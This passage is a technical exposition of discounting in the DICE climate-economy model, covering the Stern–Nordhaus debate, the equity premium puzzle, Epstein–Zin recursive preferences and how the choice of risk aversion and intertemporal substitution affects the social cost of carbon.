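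Nordhaus's other main objection is that low-return climate spending helps future people less than ordinary investment would. If such investments earn 4.4 per cent, $100 invested today grows to about $7,400 in a century. Spending that $100 to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now would leave people then worse off than investing it. This argument holds if someone invests the money and passes it on. If the present generation consumes the $100 instead, future people get neither the investment nor the cooler climate.

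Those who favour Stern's approach also question what market returns measure. People alive today set these returns by deciding when to spend their own money, and future generations have no part in those decisions. A saver's preference for consuming now rather than later is little evidence of what she owes to strangers in 2150. Taxes make the evidence harder to interpret, because an investment's return before tax differs from the return the saver receives. Barrage and Nordhaus concede in the published article that the right tax treatment for long-term discounting is a vexing issue.

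Barrage and Nordhaus write in the draft that matching observed returns does not endorse the existing distribution of income, just as a marine biologist doesn't judge the eating habits of whales. This is reasonable for a baseline, which is a forecast, but harder to accept for the optimal path, where the same ρ and φ determine how much present people should sacrifice for later ones. Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call the two parameters normative.

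Market behaviour constrains the prescriptive approach in one way, because a planner with a low discount rate wants more investment of every kind. With DICE's capital share and depreciation rate and 2 per cent annual output growth, a discount rate of 4.4 per cent implies saving about 25 per cent of output in the long run, and Stern's 2.1 per cent implies about 30 per cent. If people save less than that, the modelled economy is richer than the real one. In DICE-2023, early emissions are higher under low discount rates because the extra saving raises output.

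Ye and colleagues ran both sets of parameters through their version of DICE. In the scenario where AI affects growth only modestly, the optimal SCC for 2025 is $118 per tonne with Stern's discounting and $40 with DICE-2016's, and warming in 2100 is 2.4 °C and 2.9 °C respectively. The SCC is $53 with the average parameters from a survey of economists (ρ = 1.1 per cent and φ = 1.35) and $55 with those from a survey of philosophers, a far smaller gap than the one between Stern's and Nordhaus's parameters.

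*Meta-emulation* (2025) finds that, across published estimates, raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the median SCC by $18 per tonne of CO2, and raising φ by 1 lowers it by $21 (all figures converted). For estimates near the top of the range, the same increase in ρ lowers the SCC by about $90, since the largest estimates depend most on the distant future.

### Which market return?

The descriptive approach also has a problem, because markets offer several returns. Barrage and Nordhaus put the real return on a safe investment at about 2 per cent a year and the equity premium, the average extra return on risky investments, at about 5 percentage points. A standard utility curve explains almost none of this gap, even though it implies that people who dislike risk demand a reward for bearing it.

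Suppose consumption next year will be either the same as now or 4 per cent higher, with equal odds. Average growth is 2 per cent and the standard deviation is 2 points, roughly how much consumption has varied in rich countries. With φ = 1.5, an extra dollar is worth 1 if consumption stays flat and 1.04^(−1.5) = 0.943 if it rises, because people need the dollar less when they consume more. With ρ = 1 per cent, the price of a sure dollar next year is the average of these two values divided by 1.01, or $0.962, so the safe return is 3.97 per cent.

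A share that pays $1.00 if consumption stays flat and $1.04 if it rises should sell at a discount, because it pays more when money is worth less. Its price is (½ × 1.00 + ½ × 1.04 × 0.943) / 1.01 = $0.980 and its average payoff is $1.02, so its average return is 4.03 per cent. The equity premium in this economy is 0.06 percentage points, about one eightieth of the observed figure.

The general formula for a share that moves one for one with consumption is

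premium = φ × σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. (In the emissions equation, the same letter stands for CO2 per dollar of output.) Real share prices vary much more than consumption, by perhaps 16 per cent a year. Even if they moved in perfect step with consumption, the premium would be only 1.5 × 0.02 × 0.16, or about half a point. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described this mismatch in 1985 and called it the equity premium puzzle.

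An obvious remedy is to raise φ until the premium fits. But φ also measures the dislike of uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be richer next year and have a high φ want to borrow against that future, and only a very high interest rate will stop them. Uncertainty works the other way, because it makes people want to save in case things go badly. With both effects included,

safe return = ρ + φg − ½φ²σ².

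With ρ = 1 per cent, g = 2 per cent and σ = 2 per cent, the two formulas give:

| φ | Equity premium | Safe return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.06% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 50 | 2% | 51% |
| 125 | 5% | −62% |
| Observed | about 5% | about 2% |

Each increase in φ up to 50 raises the safe return further above the observed 2 per cent. Beyond that, increases lower it, because investors' fear of bad years has the larger effect. At the φ that produces a 5-point premium, investors would give up most of their money for certainty. No row of the table comes close to both observed figures. In 1989 Philippe Weil called the excessive safe return the risk-free rate puzzle. Finance researchers have since built models that produce both returns, many of them with Epstein–Zin preferences.

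The DICE calibration avoids these puzzles by targeting a single rate of return. With φ = 1.5, the model has practically one return, about 4 per cent, which is too high for a safe investment and too low for a risky one. This matters for climate policy because the right discount rate for a wind farm or a carbon tax depends on whether cutting emissions is a safe or a risky investment.

### The risk adjustment in DICE-2023

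In the 2024 article, Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the simple calibration of their draft. They kept the welfare function but put a risk-adjusted rate in place of ρ:

ρ* = ρ − ½φ²σ²t + (climate beta × premium).

The climate beta measures how strongly the payoff from cutting emissions moves with the wider economy. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) uses the standard finance rule that an investment should earn the safe return plus its beta times the risk premium. With a climate beta of 1, a world 10 per cent poorer than expected also gains 10 per cent less from its past emission cuts, so the cuts are as risky as the economy itself and should earn the full premium. With a beta of 0, the payoff is unrelated to how well the economy does, and the safe rate applies. With a negative beta, emission cuts pay most when people are poor, like insurance, and should earn less than the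 safe rate.

Barrage and Nordhaus set the climate beta at 0.5, an intermediate value. They describe the empirical basis as thin, and other researchers' estimates range widely. With a risk premium of 5 per cent, a beta of 0.5 adds 2.5 percentage points to the discount rate.

The middle term lowers the rate, and by more for later years. In this term, σ measures uncertainty about average growth from now to year t, rather than year-to-year fluctuations. Suppose growth will average either 1 or 3 per cent over the next century, with equal odds, so that σ is 1 percentage point, and take ρ = 0 and φ = 1. If growth is slow, $1,000 in a century is worth $370 today, and if it is fast, $52. The average is $211, whereas a sure growth rate of 2 per cent gives only $138. The slow-growth case contributes most of the average because future money is worth more in that case. The effective discount rate is therefore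 1.57 per cent instead of 2, and the gap widens with time because an error in average growth compounds.

The article's main text gives no numbers for ρ and φ. The published code sets ρ at 0.1 per cent, the same as Stern's, and φ at 0.95. With growth of about 2 per cent, these values reproduce both of the near-term rates in the article:

- safe return: 0.1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.0 per cent
- rate for climate investments: 2.0 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 per cent.

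The middle term is close to zero at first, but over a century it subtracts ½ × 0.95² × 0.01² × 100, or about 0.45 percentage points.

The near-term rate is 4.5 per cent in both the draft and the article, but in the draft it came from impatience and growth, while in the article more than half of it is a reward for risk. Although the code sets ρ = 0.1 per cent, ρ* replaces ρ throughout the welfare function, so the low value does not mean that Nordhaus came round to Stern's view. Wellbeing a century from now gets a weight of about 12 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in Stern's review.

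The adjustment improves DICE by letting it use a risky rate without assuming that people are very impatient. But the 5 per cent premium is an input taken from historical data, whereas the utility curve with φ = 0.95 would produce a premium of only about 0.04 percentage points. The planner still knows the whole future and never has to react to a disaster. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the approach has trouble accounting for the equity premium puzzle.

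Barrage and Nordhaus also acknowledge that the precautionary term can make the planner inconsistent over time. In 2020, the planner applies a low rate to the distant future because growth over such a long period is uncertain. A planner who started afresh in 2100 would reset t to zero, apply a higher rate to the same years and want to change the plan. They interpret this as learning, because by 2100 people will know how growth turned out. Ye and colleagues avoid the issue by using a constant rate, because a changing rate would also alter saving and obscure the effect of AI that they want to measure.

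*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) handles the same risk without a separate climate beta. It simulates many futures and discounts each using the Ramsey rule with that future's own growth rate. Fast-growth futures have both larger damages and higher discount rates, so the average already includes this correlation, and adding a premium would count it twice. The analysis cites several lines of evidence for a safe rate of 2 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, DICE-2023 gives an SCC for 2020 of $176, and limiting warming to 2 °C passes the cost–benefit test.

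### The values in each version

The table applies each version's parameters to the same steady growth of 2 per cent a year, so only the preferences differ. Growth slows over time in the actual versions, which would raise the values in the last column.

| Version | ρ | φ | Near-term rate | $1,000 of damage in a century counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-1992 | 3% | 1 | 5.0% | $7 |
| DICE-2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4 |
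| DICE-2013 and DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.4% | $13 |
| DICE-2023, April 2023 draft | 1% | 1.5 | 4.0% | $19 |
| DICE-2023, 2024 article | 0.1% plus risk adjustment | 0.95 | 4.5% | $18 |
| Stern's review, for comparison | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $125 |

The two calibrations of DICE-2023 are easy to confuse because the draft and the 2024 article have the same title. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, attributes ρ = 1 per cent and φ = 1.5 to the article, although they come from the draft. This error is harmless if the two values are used together, but combining parts of both calibrations distorts the discount rate. Adding the article's risk premium to the draft's parameters gives a rate of 6.5 per cent, at which the $1,000 counts as less than $2. Using the article's ρ and φ without the premium gives 2 per cent, at which the $1,000 counts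 as about $138.

Similar mistakes are easy to make with older versions. WhyNot's *Simulator for Nordhaus' 2007 DICE model* uses the 2013 values as its defaults, including φ = 1.45 instead of 2. Changing only ρ in the newest code can also give misleading results. DICEModel, a Julia version of DICE-2023, comes with a warning that the original code recalibrates other quantities along with the discount rate, so users have to change several parameters together.

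### One number for three attitudes

Hogan and Wagner point out that Nordhaus and Paul Sztorc acknowledged in the 2013 manual that φ often represents risk aversion as well as aversion to inequality between generations. This dual role makes no difference in a model without uncertainty. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), by Cai, Judd and Lontzek, explains that DICE-2007 is equivalent to an Epstein–Zin model with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ) of 0.5 and any value of risk aversion (γ).

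When the future is uncertain, raising φ to reflect greater aversion to risk can lower the present value of future damage, because it also raises the discount rate. Under the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1 per cent and growth averaging 2 per cent, doubling φ from 1.5 to 3 raises the rate from 4 to 7 per cent. The present value of $1,000 of damage a century from now then falls from $19 to about $1. Uncertainty about yearly growth, with σ at 2 per cent, lowers the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Raising φ would increase the present value of damage only if a catastrophe could leave future people poorer than people are today.

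The same curve also determines how much a dollar is worth to richer and poorer people alive at the same time. With φ = 1.5, a dollar is worth about 32 times as much to someone with a tenth of the consumption. This doesn't affect DICE's results, because the model has one region and one average person, but it does affect models with several regions. Taken literally, this difference would justify very large transfers from rich countries to poor ones. In RICE, the regional version of DICE, Nordhaus avoided that conclusion with Negishi weights, which put less weight on the wellbeing of poorer regions so that a dollar counts the same everywhere. DICEModel lets users choose the weights and treats regions equally by default.

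In a 2007 response to Stern's review, the economist Angus Deaton objected to using one curve for all three purposes. Hogan and Wagner quote him asking whether economists are comfortable with an "essentially arbitrary" formula that links risk, time and the treatment of rich and poor. Epstein–Zin preferences in their usual form separate only the attitude to risk from the other two, so a single number still determines how much a dollar counts when it goes to a richer future generation or to a richer person alive today.

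## The Epstein–Zin recursion and how it fits into DICE

Standard DICE applies one utility curve to both dates and uncertain outcomes. The Epstein–Zin formula deals with the two in turn. At any date, the planner knows today's consumption, c, and faces an uncertain level of welfare from the next date onwards, U′. The planner first converts U′ into a certainty equivalent, using relative risk aversion, γ:

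CE = (E[U′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)),

where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The planner then combines this sure amount with today's consumption, using the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, and the discount factor, β:

U = [(1−β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × CE^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

Putting the first line into the second gives the formula in its usual form:

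U = [(1−β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × (E[U′^(1−γ)])^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ))]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

The formula is recursive because U′ comes from the same calculation one date later. U is welfare measured in units of consumption, so a U of 75 is as good as consuming 75 with certainty at every date.

David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed the theory behind this two-step approach in 1978. Epstein and Zin extended it in 1989 to an infinite horizon and to other ways of judging risk, and Philippe Weil published closely related work in 1989 and 1990. Climate economists generally call the formula above Epstein–Zin, but Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, call it Kreps–Porteus preferences and reserve the name Epstein–Zin for the wider family.

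### A two-date example

Suppose consumption is 100 today and either 50 or 150 tomorrow, with equal odds. Tomorrow is the last date, and both dates have equal weight. With γ = 10, the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 54.0. With ψ = 1.5, the power 1 − 1/ψ is one third, so the planner averages the cube roots of 100 and 54.0, which are 4.64 and 3.78, and cubes the result to get welfare of 74.7.

If γ falls to 2/3 and ψ stays the same, the certainty equivalent rises to 91.0 and welfare to 95.5. The table adds other combinations:

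| | γ = 2/3 | γ = 2 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of tomorrow | 91.0 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Welfare with ψ = 1.5 | 95.5 | 86.9 | 74.7 |
| Welfare with ψ = 0.5 | 95.3 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

In this example γ matters much more than ψ. Raising γ from 2/3 to 10 lowers welfare by about 21 points when ψ is 1.5. Lowering ψ from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers it by at most 5 points, because the only difference left to smooth after the first step is between 100 and the certainty equivalent. Over a century of growth, consumption differs far more between dates, so ψ matters more.

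### When the formula reduces to standard DICE

If γ = 1/ψ, the power (1−1/ψ)/(1−γ) equals 1. Raising both sides of the formula to the power 1 − 1/ψ then gives

U^(1−1/ψ) = (1−β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × E[U′^(1−1/ψ)].

Replacing U′ with its own formula, and repeating this for every later date, gives a discounted sum of expected utilities, which is the welfare function of standard DICE with φ = 1/ψ. Two cells in the table have this welfare function: the one with γ = 2/3 and ψ = 1.5, and the one with γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5.

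If the future is certain, γ has no effect. The average of a single number is that number, so the powers 1−γ and 1/(1−γ) cancel and CE equals U′. Deterministic DICE therefore has the same optimal path for any γ, provided ψ = 1/φ. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, which presents DSICE, a DICE-based model with random shocks, uses this to check its code. With all shocks removed, the paths from the recursive version match those from an ordinary optimisation to at least three digits.

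The order of the two steps also matters. If a planner instead scored each whole future first and then took a single certainty equivalent over the scores, the plans would generally be inconsistent unless γ = 1/ψ, because past consumption would change how the planner judges the remaining risks. Backus and colleagues warn that combining attitudes to time and risk can easily cause this problem. The recursion avoids it because the planner in 2050 uses the same U that the planner in 2020 expected to use.

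### The stochastic discount factor

To value a climate policy, the planner needs to know what a dollar in some future situation is worth today. Economists call this value, per unit of probability, the stochastic discount factor. It takes three derivatives of the recursion:

- An extra dollar today raises U by (1−β) × c^(−1/ψ) × U^(1/ψ).
- An extra unit of welfare tomorrow, in a situation with probability p, raises U by p × β × U^(1/ψ) × CE^(γ−1/ψ) × U′^(−γ).
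- An extra dollar in that situation raises U′ by (1−β) × c′^(−1/ψ) × U′^(1/ψ).

Multiplying the last two, dividing by the first and leaving out the probability gives

stochastic discount factor = β × (c′/c)^(−1/ψ) × (U′/CE)^(1/ψ−γ).

The first two factors also appear in standard DICE, where a dollar is worth less if it comes later or goes to richer people. The last factor is new and compares realized welfare, U′, with its certainty equivalent, CE. If γ is above 1/ψ, the power is negative, so a dollar is worth more when welfare falls short of CE. If γ = 1/ψ, the factor is always 1. *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (Lujan, 2026) has the same factor in its Euler equation, which describes the best trade-off between spending now and saving.

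In the two-date example with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, a promise of one dollar if consumption falls to 50 is worth $1.63 today, while a promise of one dollar if consumption rises to 150 is worth a few thousandths of a cent. With γ = 2/3, the two promises are worth $0.79 and $0.38. Raising risk aversion from 2/3 to 10 therefore roughly doubles the value of a policy that pays off only in the bad outcome, and makes a policy that pays off only in the good outcome nearly worthless.

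The new factor depends on U′, which covers all later dates, not just on consumption tomorrow. Suppose scientists discover in 2050 that an ice sheet has begun an irreversible collapse that will do most of its damage after 2150. Consumption in 2050 hardly changes, so under expected utility the value of a dollar in 2050 hardly changes either. If the news lowers U′ to 10 per cent below CE, a planner with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 values the dollar 2.7 times as highly. The SCC weights damage in each future year by the product of these factors up to that year, so with these preferences bad news about the distant future affects the SCC immediately.

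Separate parameters also help resolve one of the puzzles about market returns. With growth of 2 ± 2 per cent a year, the standard curve with φ = 10 implied a safe return of 19 per cent. In the same economy, γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 give a safe return of 2.0 per cent, close to the observed rate. The equity premium is still 0.4 percentage points, so even with these preferences, independent year-to-year fluctuations in growth cannot explain the observed premium.

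### DICE as a Bellman equation

When DICE includes uncertain events, the planner needs a rule for what to do in each situation instead of a fixed plan. Richard Bellman's method finds this rule by giving each situation a value, equal to the best achievable combination of today's utility and the value of the situation that follows. In DICE, a situation S consists of the state variables plus whatever the modeller has made uncertain, such as whether the world has passed a tipping point.

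Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, write such an equation with yearly steps for a close relative of DICE. With the five-year steps of DICE it becomes

V(S, t) = the maximum, over consumption and the control rate μ, of

5 × L × c^(1−1/ψ) / (1−1/ψ) + β × (E[((1−1/ψ) × V(S′, t+1))^z])^(1/z) / (1−1/ψ),

with z = (1−γ) / (1−1/ψ) and β = (1+ρ)^(−5).

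L is population and c is consumption per person. V is the U of the recursion raised to the power 1−1/ψ and multiplied by a constant, so the plan that maximises one also maximises the other. The equations for output, emissions, carbon and temperature determine S′, the situation five years later. Because DICE treats population as known in advance, population growth multiplies every possible V(S′) by the same factor and doesn't affect the attitude to risk. If population were uncertain, the power z would apply to that uncertainty too, and γ would no longer describe only the dislike of uncertain consumption.

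The factor 1−1/ψ inside the expectation is needed when ψ is below 1, because V is then negative. With ψ = 0.5, utility is −1/c, and V is −0.02 or −0.0067 for the gamble on 50 or 150. Without the factor, the recursion would raise these negative numbers to the power z. With γ = 2.5, z is 1.5, and a negative number has no real power of 1.5. With γ = 9, z is 8, and the result is positive, so the worse outcome appears better. Multiplying V by 1−1/ψ, which is also negative, makes it positive before raising it to the power z, and dividing by the same factor afterwards restores the sign. With γ = 10, the result is −0.0185, or −1/54.0, which agrees with the certainty equivalent of 54.0.

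Lujan describes the same problem in another form. When ψ is below 1, U^(1−1/ψ) falls as welfare rises, so a modeller who stores it without dividing by 1−1/ψ has to minimise it. This affects most versions of DICE, including DICE-2007 (ψ = 0.5) and DICE-2016 (ψ = 0.69), but not the 2024 article, where ψ is 1.05.

Two other features of standard DICE are harmless under expected utility but distort a recursive version. First, the DICE-2016 code subtracts constants from each period's utility. Under expected utility, these constants don't change the optimal path. Here they shift V before the recursion raises it to a power, which changes the planner's risk aversion and can change the sign of V. Second, the 2024 version of DICE-2023 adds a risk premium to the discount rate. Epstein–Zin preferences already generate this premium through the planner's risk aversion, so keeping the adjustment counts it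 twice.

DSICE uses yearly steps because, according to its model description, random productivity makes them necessary. Keeping five-year steps would make each random draw cover five years of shocks. A standard deviation of 2 per cent a year would then become about 4.5 per cent per step if shocks are independent across years.

DSICE, like standard DICE, calculates the SCC as a ratio. It divides the fall in V from one more tonne of carbon in the air by the rise in V from one more dollar of capital. Because the SCC is a ratio, it is the same whether a modeller stores U or V. Both changes in V depend on S, so the SCC in 2050 depends on whether growth has been fast or slow, whereas standard DICE gives a single value for that year.

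### Caring when the news arrives

Choosing γ and ψ separately also determines a third attitude, the planner's preference about when uncertainty is resolved. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) describes someone whose consumption is certain for two periods and then stays high or low forever, depending on a coin toss. The toss can happen in one period or in two. Nothing the person does depends on the result, so an earlier toss has no practical use. A planner with expected utility doesn't care when the toss happens. A planner with Epstein–Zin preferences prefers the early toss if γ is above 1/ψ and the late toss if γ is below it.

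Adding a third date to the earlier example shows why. Consumption is 100 at each of the first two dates and 50 or 150 at the last, with γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and a weight of one half on the future at each step.

If the toss happens at the last date, the planner at the middle date combines the gamble, worth 54.0, with the sure 100. Welfare is 74.7 there and 86.7 at the first date. If the toss happens at the middle date, the planner knows by then whether the remaining path is 100 and 50, which is worth 72.1, or 100 and 150, which is worth 123.3. At the first date, the planner therefore faces a gamble between 72.1 and 123.3, which is narrower than one between 50 and 150 because each outcome includes the sure 100. Its certainty equivalent is 77.8, and welfare at the first date is 88.5.

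The planner would therefore give up about 2 per cent of consumption at every date just to learn the result sooner. Epstein and colleagues call this share the timing premium. It is much larger with the persistent risks that finance models assume.

Epstein and colleagues consider several reasons for preferring early news and find none of them fully convincing. Kreps and Porteus suggested that early news might help with plans that the model leaves out, but Epstein and colleagues want a more concrete story before accepting that this could justify a large premium. Anxiety seems a better reason but conflicts with the recursion. Anxious people mind a risk more the longer they have to live with it, so they would grow more willing to accept a gamble as its date approached, and the recursion rules out such changes of mind. Some people also refuse to learn medical test results that would be useful to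 them.

In climate models, the preference for early information is hard to isolate because early information is also useful. A planner who learns in 2040 that climate sensitivity is high can cut emissions faster. In an Epstein–Zin model with γ above 1/ψ, the planner also prefers to learn early for its own sake, so the estimated value of climate research includes both the practical benefit and this preference.

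### Intertemporal risk aversion

Christian Traeger, an economist who has worked on several recursive versions of DICE, describes the gap between γ and 1/ψ without referring to news. With ψ = 1.5 and equal weights on two dates, a certain consumption path of 50 and then 150 is as good as 91 at both dates. Traeger asks whether the planner would also be indifferent between a sure 91 and a coin toss between 50 and 150 at a single date. A planner with expected utility would be indifferent, because the same utility function governs both comparisons. A planner who prefers the sure 91 is intertemporally risk averse. With γ = 10, the toss is worth only as much as a sure 54, so the preference is strong.

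The 91 in this example already accounts for the planner's dislike of uneven consumption. Intertemporal risk aversion is the dislike of risk that remains, and it applies to welfare itself. In the Epstein–Zin formula, it exists exactly when γ is above 1/ψ, which is also the condition for preferring early news. For γ = 10, the curvature that represents it is 28 when ψ = 1.5 but only 8 when ψ = 0.5, so two models with the same γ can imply quite different degrees of caution about total welfare.

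Bommier, Lanz and Zuber's *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (2014) applies the same idea to the collapse of civilisation. Suppose wellbeing is constant until the collapse and the planner does not discount it. A planner who adds up wellbeing over time is then indifferent between a collapse in exactly 200 years and an even chance of one in 10 or 390 years. Bommier and colleagues think a sensible planner would want to avoid the risk of an early collapse, and that standard climate models leave out this preference.

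### Does the recursion have a solution?

The recursion defines today's welfare in terms of tomorrow's, for ever. Some combinations of preferences and growth leave it without any finite answer. Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, reduce the problem to one number:

Λ = β × G^(1−1/ψ).

G is the risk-adjusted long-run yearly growth factor of consumption. It is the certainty equivalent of total growth over a very long period, expressed per year. If the economy's states stay within a bounded range, the recursion has exactly one solution when Λ is below 1 and no finite solution otherwise.

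For consumption growth of 2 ± 2 per cent a year and γ = 10, G is about 1.018. With ψ = 1.5 and ρ = 1.5 per cent, Λ is 0.991 and a solution exists, but lowering ρ to Stern's 0.1 per cent raises Λ to 1.005 and no solution exists. At this ψ the planner is so willing to postpone consumption that endless growth makes welfare infinite unless ρ exceeds about 0.6 per cent. When ψ is below 1, lower growth raises Λ instead. With ψ = 0.5, Λ equals β/G, which exceeds 1 only if risk-adjusted growth is negative enough that G falls below β.

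Only lasting shocks, such as a permanent loss of productivity, affect G. Borovička and Stachurski find that temporary fluctuations around a trend, such as one bad harvest, have no effect on whether a solution exists. Persistent swings in growth can have a large effect on G. In a well-known finance calibration with such swings, G is 1.00045 a month at γ = 7.5 and 0.99964 at γ = 12.5. At γ = 12.5, the planner finds an economy that grows by about 1.8 per cent a year on average no better than one that is certain to shrink by 0.4 per cent a year.

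These results assume a bounded range, which normally distributed shocks violate. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, drop the assumption and find a similar pattern. A solution exists if risk-adjusted growth is not too fast when ψ is above 1, or not too slow when ψ is below 1. The margin can be small. In the economy that Mehra and Prescott used for the equity premium puzzle, the recursion has no solution if growth is raised by about 5 per cent in one case with high ψ, or lowered by about 3 per cent in one case with low ψ.

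The case ψ = 1 needs separate treatment. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) proves that a single solution exists if extreme growth rates are rare enough, and that there may be several if they are not. Montrucchio and Stanca show that a model with persistent disaster risk can have more than one solution at ψ = 1. This is a problem for climate economics, which often focuses on disasters, because different solutions can rank the same policies differently.

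These problems mostly don't arise in DICE itself. Its productivity growth falls to zero in the long run, so without permanent shocks G approaches 1 and any positive ρ is enough. In practice, modellers also stop at a final date (DSICE stops after 600 years), and a recursion with a final date always has a solution as long as the averages are finite. But if Λ would be above 1 without the final date, the results depend on which date the modeller picks.

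Rare extremes remain a problem even when a solution exists. Suppose consumption will be 100, apart from a one-in-a-million chance that it will be 1. The certainty equivalent is 99.99 with γ = 2, but 4.6 with γ = 10. At the higher γ, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. DSICE avoids this by replacing unbounded shocks with a finite set of productivity levels, fitted to past consumption data. The aim was to keep unlikely extremes from driving the SCC, as in Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", where unbounded risk can make the value of avoiding a catastrophe infinite. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the results depend on the range of allowed shocks whenever γ is high.

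### Choosing a plan that is worse in every outcome

Antoine Bommier and several co-authors object to the formula itself. They argue that a sensible planner should never choose one plan when another is better however the uncertainty turns out, a property economists call monotonicity. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) finds that several of the models proposed by Epstein, Zin and Weil lack this property.

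With γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and equal weights on two dates, it is easy to construct a case:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption today | 100 | 200 |
| Consumption tomorrow, heads or tails | 50 or 150 | 15.5 or 70 |
| Welfare if heads were certain | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| Welfare if tails were certain | 123.3 | 123.9 |
| Welfare before the toss | 74.7 | 74.3 |

The planner chooses plan A even though plan B is better whether the coin lands heads or tails, because the planner applies γ only to tomorrow's part of each plan. Plan B puts more of its welfare into today, which leaves a relatively wider gamble tomorrow, and the planner penalizes it for that.

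A defender can answer that the planner must choose before the toss and may reasonably dislike the risk. This is a fair defence of the formula as a description of how investors behave, but a weaker one when the formula is used to recommend climate policy, because the government would then follow a plan that its own preferences rank lower whatever happens. The violation is small here, about half a per cent of welfare, and disappears if ψ = 1 or γ = 1/ψ.

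Bommier and colleagues find that two other kinds of recursive preference do respect monotonicity. In one, due to Hirofumi Uzawa and Larry Epstein, the discount rate varies with the level of consumption. The other, risk-sensitive preferences, comes from work by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion*, an earlier working paper, reaches the stronger conclusion that these are the only monotone preferences that also stay the same from one date to the next. Risk-sensitive preferences use the recursion

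V = u(c) − (β/κ) × ln E[exp(−κ × V′)],

where u is a utility curve that depends on ψ, and κ measures the dislike of risk. If every possible V′ rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by exactly that amount. Moving sure welfare between today and tomorrow therefore cannot change how the planner judges the gamble, and plan B always wins.

Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, report another advantage of monotone recursive preferences, which is that people whose future income is uncertain always save more if they are more risk averse. Under the Epstein–Zin formula, risk can raise or lower saving. Backus and colleagues show that when the return on savings is uncertain, a larger allowance for risk leads people to save more if ψ is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

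A drawback of risk-sensitive preferences is that, unlike Epstein–Zin preferences, they do not judge gambles purely by proportions. With ψ = 1.5, a given percentage change in consumption has a larger effect on utility as people become richer, so under risk-sensitive preferences a world ten times richer would be more averse to a 10 per cent loss. With ψ = 0.5, it would be much less averse. Many climate models assume several-fold growth over the coming century, so the planner's relative risk aversion would change considerably between now and 2100 simply because incomes rose. Lujan notes that the two approaches coincide at ψ = 1, because logarithmic utility depends only on proportions. A modeller who accepts ψ = 1 can have the properties of both, but this fixes the parameter that Epstein–Zin preferences were meant to free.

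Bommier, Lanz and Zuber propose another alternative for climate policy, which multiplies utilities over time instead of adding them:

welfare = (1 − exp(−ε × total utility before the collapse)) / ε.

The parameter ε sets how averse the planner is to risk in total utility. The planner takes an ordinary expectation, so the timing of news doesn't matter in itself. Pure time preference is zero, so the planner discounts the future only because of the possibility of collapse and aversion to risk. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber calibrate this multiplicative model and the standard additive one to the same DICE-2007 baseline, then let the yearly risk of collapse rise with the stock of greenhouse gases. Switching to the multiplicative model affects policy about as much as making the collapse risk 100 times larger in the additive model. Because they compare against standard expected utility, they don't show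 how far an Epstein–Zin planner would differ from a monotone one.

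## Choosing values for risk aversion and intertemporal substitution

The Epstein–Zin recursion lets a modeller set risk aversion (γ) and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ) separately, but does not determine their values. The choice has large effects on the SCC. When Hogan and Wagner put these preferences and an uncertain climate sensitivity into DICE-2016, raising ψ from 0.69 to 1.5 with γ fixed at 1.45 raised the SCC for 2015 from $30 to $137 per tonne.

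Many climate papers take ψ = 1.5 and a γ of around 10 from finance, where economists chose these values to match the returns on shares and safe investments. Estimates of ψ based on how people's spending responds to interest rates are usually well below 1.

### Long-run risk

When growth shocks are independent from year to year, even γ = 10 explains less than a tenth of the observed equity premium. The finance economists Bansal and Yaron (2004), in *Risks for the Long Run*, kept γ at 10 and changed the growth process instead. In their model, consumption growth in any month is

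0.15% + x + ordinary shock,

where x is a slow-moving part of growth that follows

x next month = 0.979 × x this month + small shock.

The ordinary shock has a standard deviation of 0.78 per cent and the small one of about 0.034 per cent. x is hard to notice in monthly consumption because it accounts for only 4.4 per cent of the variation in growth. But half of a small shock's effect on growth remains after almost three years. A typical small shock therefore changes the eventual level of consumption by 0.034 / (1 − 0.979), or about 1.6 per cent, twice as much as a typical ordinary shock.

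If γ is above 1/ψ, bad news about x immediately makes a dollar worth more, even though consumption has barely moved. The same news lowers share prices, so investors demand a large reward for holding shares. Dividends in the model respond to x three times as strongly as consumption does, which makes shares even riskier. Bansal and Yaron add a second risk by letting the size of the shocks drift over time.

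They chose the growth numbers to match American consumption and dividends from 1929 to 1998, and compared the resulting returns with the market:

| Growth process | γ | ψ | Equity premium | Safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 10 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Slow-moving part | 10 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Slow-moving part | 10 | 1.5 | 4.2% | 1.3% |
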